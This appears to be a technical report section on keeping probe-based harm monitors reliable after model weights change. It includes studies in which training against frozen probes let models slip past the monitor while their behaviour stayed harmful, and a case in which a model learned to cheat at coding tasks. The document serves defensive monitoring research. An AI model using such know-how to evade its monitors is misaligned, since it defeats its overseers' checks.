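If a monitor's false positive rate is p, the probability that it flags none of n randomly chosen harmless requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A host that sees no false alarms in 300 such requests can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the false positive rate is at most about 1%. With no false alarms in 100 requests, the limit is about 3%.

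If there are some false alarms, the same claim needs more requests.

| False alarms in the test | Harmless requests needed to claim at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

Even a monitor whose true false-alarm rate is 0.5% would pass this test, with no false alarms in 299 requests, only 22% of the time. The host therefore needs either a larger test or a threshold set to keep the rate well below 1%.

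The size of the calibration set matters for the same reason. Suppose the host sets the threshold so that exactly 1% of its calibration requests score at or above it, and flags only scores above the threshold. The true flagging rate then averages about 1%, but it varies with the requests the host drew. It has a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding 3% if the host used 100 requests, 2.1% if it used 300, and 1.6% if it used 1,000.

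A host that wants more certainty from a small set can put the threshold at the highest score among 300 harmless requests. The true false-alarm rate is then at most 1%, with 95% confidence. It will average about 0.3%, so the monitor will catch fewer harmful requests than it would at a 1% rate.

All of this assumes that the requests are a random and independent sample of the traffic. Three hundred variations on ten templates provide little more evidence than ten requests.

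Measuring the share of harmful requests a monitor catches requires a separate sample, but it can be smaller because hosts seldom need to know that share to within a percentage point. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 harmful requests, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

### Mapping the activations back

Duan tested a repair that falls between recalibrating and refitting. The host runs the same prompts through the original and the altered model, fits a map that turns the altered model's activations back into the original's, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. The prompts need no labels, and the map can correct a rotation of the activations, which a new threshold can't.

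The repair succeeded in all 111 of Duan's tests in which fine-tuning had damaged a probe, but Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests form bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.70 catches about 6% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate, so a repaired monitor could meet Duan's criteria and still be useless to a host.

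Shire and Kim tested whether such a repair also made the old threshold correct again. With a general linear map, the false positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a map that could only rotate or reflect the activations, it was off by that much in 13 of the 27. A host that uses this method should therefore recalibrate the threshold afterwards. If the host still has its labelled prompts, refitting the monitor is simpler.

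### Fitting a new probe

Refitting takes little data. Llorente-Saguer fitted probes on 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 harmful prompts and equal numbers of harmless ones, drew five random samples of each size, and averaged the results over 12 small models. The difference-in-means probe stopped improving at about 50 prompts of each kind. A probe optimised to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones was still improving at 100 of each, the largest number tested. At that size, it caught about 80% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 71% for the difference-in-means probe.

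These numbers are a minimum, because the fitting prompts came only from AdvBench and Alpaca. A host also needs matched prompts and examples from every category of harm it cares about.

A host that kept the original probe's labelled prompts can run them through the altered model, record the new activations and fit a new probe. Fitting a difference-in-means probe takes less than a millisecond, but the testing that follows takes more work. The new probe's scores are on a new scale, so it needs its own threshold, which the host should set using harmless requests that weren't used for fitting. Otherwise the threshold will usually be too low, because a probe tends to score its own harmless training examples lower than new ones.

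Refitting helps most when the harm direction has moved but the model still separates harmful from harmless requests. The clearest example is Gemma 3, where a probe from the base model failed on the chat model. A direction fitted on each version's own activations reached an AUROC of at least 0.969 on the base, chat and abliterated versions. By contrast, refitting brought no gain on average on the seven abliterated copies.

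Refitting here happens once, after training ends. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) instead updates its probes continuously during training and uses them to supply the training signal.

### Using a separate text classifier

A separate text classifier is the natural alternative when a host can't repair a probe or has too many altered copies of the monitored model to test, because the classifier doesn't depend on that model's weights. Llorente-Saguer compared three such classifiers with the optimised probe on the same test prompts.

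| Detector | Weights | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | Added time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of 12 models | Uses the monitored model | 0.982 | 80% | 4 ms |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.998 | almost 100% | 50 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.994 | 93% | 74 ms |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 0.939 | 30% | 90 ms |

The probe was furthest behind WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 on HarmBench, which its training data didn't include. When Alpaca supplied the harmless prompts, the probe caught 60% of the HarmBench requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 94% and WildGuard caught all of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to probes, because the monitored models had at most 1.3 billion weights and the probes were trained on only 200 examples. Probes that read the last token in the chat template came much closer to Llama Guard 3, as reported earlier, but reading that token is also riskier on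 a copy that no longer refuses.

Not every large classifier is adequate. At a 1% false positive rate, ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones were ordinary Alpaca instructions, but only 15% to 31% when they were the alarming-sounding safe prompts from XSTest. Keeping false positives at 1% required a much higher threshold on XSTest. A host that switches to a text classifier no longer has to reset the threshold each time the weights change, but it still has to set one that suits the customer's traffic.

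A classifier adds proportionally more computation when the monitored model is smaller. Passing each request through a classifier with 7 billion weights adds about a tenth to the computation that a 70-billion-weight model needs to read it. If the monitored model has one billion weights, the classifier needs several times as much computation as the model itself.

Some hosts, including Anthropic, use a probe to select which requests to run through a classifier that needs more compute. The classifier can't catch requests that the probe misses, because it never receives them. If the probe's scores shift downward, the first sign may be that it sends fewer requests to the classifier than usual.

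### A decision procedure

A host with many altered copies can start with those most likely to have damaged the monitor. In Duan's tests, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning and 54% after LoRA fine-tuning of a quantised model, but rarely after quantisation alone. The type of monitor mattered as well. Over all these changes, probes for private information suffered such a fall in 57% of cases and probes that separated XSTest's unsafe prompts from its safe ones in 8%, with harm probes in between. For each copy, the host can then proceed as follows:

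1. Before anyone alters the model, collect about 2,000 harmless requests that resemble the customer's traffic and at least 200 harmful ones. Review the labels, put half of each set aside for testing, and decide what catch rate and false positive rate are acceptable.
2. Run the test requests through the altered copy with the old probe and the old threshold. If both rates are acceptable, keep the monitor as it is.
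3. If they aren't, set a new threshold on the other half of the harmless requests, as scored on the altered copy, and repeat the test. If the monitor now catches enough harmful requests, keep the probe and use the new threshold.
4. If it still misses too many, refit the probe on labelled requests from outside the test set. Set its threshold on harmless requests that weren't used for fitting, and test it again.
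5. If the refitted probe also falls short, use a separate text classifier, after testing it on the same requests. Choose the classifier earlier if it catches more and the host can afford the extra computation.
6. Go back to step 2 whenever the weights change. If only the traffic changes, collect new harmless requests and check the threshold again.

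## When training is aimed at the monitor itself

None of the experiments described so far used the monitor's score to train the model, so the score shifts that Lee and colleagues measured after harmful fine-tuning were a side effect. A trainer who has a copy of the monitor can instead train the model to lower the monitor's score. This training may or may not improve the model's behavior.

Some developers have a good reason to train a model to lower a probe's score. If the probe recognises harmful answers, the model might then write fewer of them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tests this idea and measures what happens to the probe.

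### How the training works

The researchers started with two models that answer harmful requests freely. One was a copy of Llama 3 8B whose refusals they had removed with Heretic, and the other was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never had refusal training. They trained both to be less harmful and a third model, Qwen3 14B, to be more honest.

Their probes read the tokens of the model's answer, whereas a request monitor reads the prompt. They fitted the harm probes at layer 19 on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. In each of 50 training steps, the model wrote answers to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. The probe gave each token of an answer a score z, positive if the token looked harmful, and the token added

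penalty = max(0, 1 + z)

to the quantity that training reduces. A token with a score of 2 adds 3, and a token with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. A second term penalised changes in the model's output on ordinary instructions, to keep the model useful. Neither term depends on whether an answer to a harmful prompt would actually help someone do harm.

In some runs, the researchers kept the probe frozen. In others, after each step, they ran the same labelled answers through the changed model and either continued fitting the existing probe or fitted a new one from scratch. They tried all three approaches with a single linear probe and with a set of 16 non-linear probes that flags a token if any one of them does.

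A separate language model then rated the answers to 40 harmful prompts from 0 (no help with the harm) to 1. The prefilled columns show a harder test, in which the answer already begins with words that agree to the request. The last row shows results for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Training | Mistral, direct | Mistral, prefilled | Llama, direct | Llama, prefilled |
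|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe, continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Linear probe, refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 16 probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 16 probes, continuously updated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 16 probes, refitted from scratch | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
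| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

For comparison, the original Llama 3 8B, with its refusals intact, scored 0.09 on direct requests and 0.59 on prefilled ones. For each model trained on probe scores, the researchers considered only training steps at which the model kept at least 95% of its average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. They chose among those steps using a different set of 100 harmful prompts.

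### Frozen probes: the activations move and the behaviour stays

With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the harm score on those 100 prompts stayed above 0.40 for every model and probe type. Activations for harmful and harmless answers had moved together along the probe's direction until the harmful ones were also on the harmless side of the boundary. The researchers' plots for Llama show this happening within the first five training steps.

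This is a score shift like the ones after harmful fine-tuning, except that here training pushed the scores in the direction that stops the monitor from flagging answers. The penalty applied to harmless answers as well as harmful ones, so shifting the scores of both together was enough to eliminate it.

A new linear probe, fitted after the model had been trained against a frozen one, could still tell the two groups apart. Its AUROC was 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. Refitting would therefore have restored a monitor that the training had made useless. The paper's tables don't give the frozen probe's AUROC after training, so it's unclear how much of its performance a new threshold would have recovered.

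### Updated probes: the behaviour changes and the direction rotates

Updating the probe prevents that shortcut, because each update puts the boundary back between the activations for harmful and harmless text. Training can then lower the penalty mainly by making the model write less harmful text or by making the two groups of activations so similar that no probe separates them. Harm scores fell, which suggests that the model did write less harmful text. To check whether the activations had become too similar to separate, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models and tested them on stored answers.

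| Model and property | AUROC before training | After training on one updated linear probe | After training on 16 updated probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

AUROC changed by at most 0.02 on data that the researchers used for neither training nor evaluation. The largest fall on any of the four kinds of test data was from 0.97 to 0.91, on Mistral.

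If the scores for harmful and harmless answers form bell curves of equal width, the drop from 0.88 to 0.85 on Mistral means that the monitor catches 19% of harmful answers at a 1% false positive rate, down from 25%.

A more serious weakness is that the probes in this test read the same stored answers before and after training, and the paper has no text-only baseline to show how much of their AUROC comes from vocabulary. In one example, the trained Llama answered a request about bombs with a harmless recipe, and a new probe scored the word "bomb" highest. The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but a keyword detector would also flag that word.

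During training, the updated linear probes rotated by up to about 90° from their starting direction. The researchers don't report how well the original probe worked on these models, so the "monitorability" in the paper's title means that a newly fitted probe works. A host that still has the original probe can't assume that it will work on the trained model.

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a precursor presented at ICML 2026, reports the same contrast between frozen and updated probes, and reports that a new probe separates harmful from harmless activations at every layer. In the later study, however, some upper layers became harder to read when the researchers refitted the probe from scratch at every step. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had already found that retraining probes after this kind of fine-tuning recovers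 high detection accuracy.

### What the models learned to do

The models trained with updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful prompts. More often they reinterpreted the request as something innocent, or produced what looked like a dangerous program with the working parts missing. Many answers, especially from Mistral, broke down into repetition or nonsense. A low harm score therefore doesn't mean the user got a sensible reply.

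The honesty results look better in this respect. The test measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. Qwen3 14B was honest on 47% of 100 prompts before training, 63% after training on one linear probe and 75% after training on a set of linear probes. Its answers stayed coherent. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented evidence, while a trained one insisted that the animal was real. The researchers chose the best training step using the same 100 prompts, which probably exaggerates the gain.

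The reduction in harmfulness is also easy to undo with further fine-tuning. Refusal ablation barely affected the models trained on continuously updated probes, presumably because they didn't depend on refusing. But after fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, the harm score of the Llama trained on 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama 3 8B stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The researchers suggest, without having tested it, that further training overrides what was only a small update to an abliterated model. A host that lets customers fine-tune such a model should expect ordinary, harmless data to make it harmful again.

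### Whether developers should train on internal signals

Critics call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique", after a 2025 post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Their strongest argument is that an internal monitor is valuable as a final check because the model hasn't been trained to pass it. A developer who trains only on a model's outputs can still examine its written reasoning and, beneath that, its activations. Once the activations are also a training target, the developer has no deeper signal to check. If the probe then detects no harm, the bad behaviour may be gone, or it may remain in a form the probe can't detect.

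In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, Nanda (2026), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on the technique. He argues that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that nobody has shown internal signals to be worse stand-ins than outputs. Internal signals might also capture things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. He doubts that training on internals would sacrifice much of a final check at present, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. If it did break linear probes, he adds, other ways of reading the activations might still work.

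Goodfire's *Intentional design* goes further and presents interpretability as a way to steer what a model learns from its training data. Goodfire sells interpretability work, so it has a commercial interest in this being true.

*Training on Interpretability Probes Is Bad in Proportion to...*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a position between the two. It argues that the danger depends on whether the internal features a probe reads are harder to change than the misbehaviour. On this view, a developer should be able to explain before training why hiding the behaviour would be harder for the model than giving it up. The frozen probes in the Zurich and Tübingen study fail that test badly, because shifting all the activations took only a few steps.

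The study also bears on Nanda's predictions. He worried more about probes that developers retrain regularly than about frozen ones. He expected that one could probably fit a new probe after training against a frozen one, and that retrained probes would work better as a training signal. The study found both. He also thought that repeated retraining would eventually produce a model that no probe can read, but the evidence for this is thin. Fifty steps (30 for honesty) did not produce such a model, and the researchers leave open what stronger optimisation would do.

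So the study refutes the claim that training against a probe always destroys the ability to monitor the model. It doesn't show that the practice is safe in a commercial developer's long training runs. It also can't show how a monitor would fare against someone trying to defeat it, because the researchers wanted theirs to keep working. They updated it, checked it afterwards, and added a penalty that kept the model close to its old behaviour. Someone who wants a harmful model to pass inspection has no reason to take these steps for the host's benefit.

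Leaving one monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that it stays reliable. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a 2026 post from the group Aether Research, describes experiments in which Qwen3 8B learned to cheat on programming tasks while being penalized based on one monitor's score. Other monitors, not used in the training, sometimes became worse at telling cheating from honest work. The experiments covered one model and one set of tasks, with few runs, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain, but a developer who keeps a monitor in reserve still has to test it after training.

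### What this means for a host

*Alignment via Training Against Probes* cites work in which researchers trained models to evade a known, fixed monitor. A monitor that a fine-tuner can read and optimise against should therefore never be the only check on the resulting model.

A host's exposure depends on who can access the probe. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and its published probe can train the model to evade the probe. Customers of a fine-tuning service usually supply only data, so the service can keep the probe's weights private, and it should not return the probe's scores. Secrecy may not be enough, though. Nanda lists as an open question how much harder it is to break a probe when the trainer can't calculate how each of the model's weights affects the probe's score.

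The second check should depend on something the fine-tuner can't alter. A separate text classifier or a probe on an unaltered copy of the model is enough for checking requests. Both protect less well when checking answers, because the altered model writes them. Aether's probes used the activations of an unaltered copy, and they still got worse in some runs because the trained model had changed how it wrote.

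The host should also never publish or share the labelled requests it uses to test and refit the probe. Even if a refitted probe passes, the host should test samples of the altered model's answers directly.
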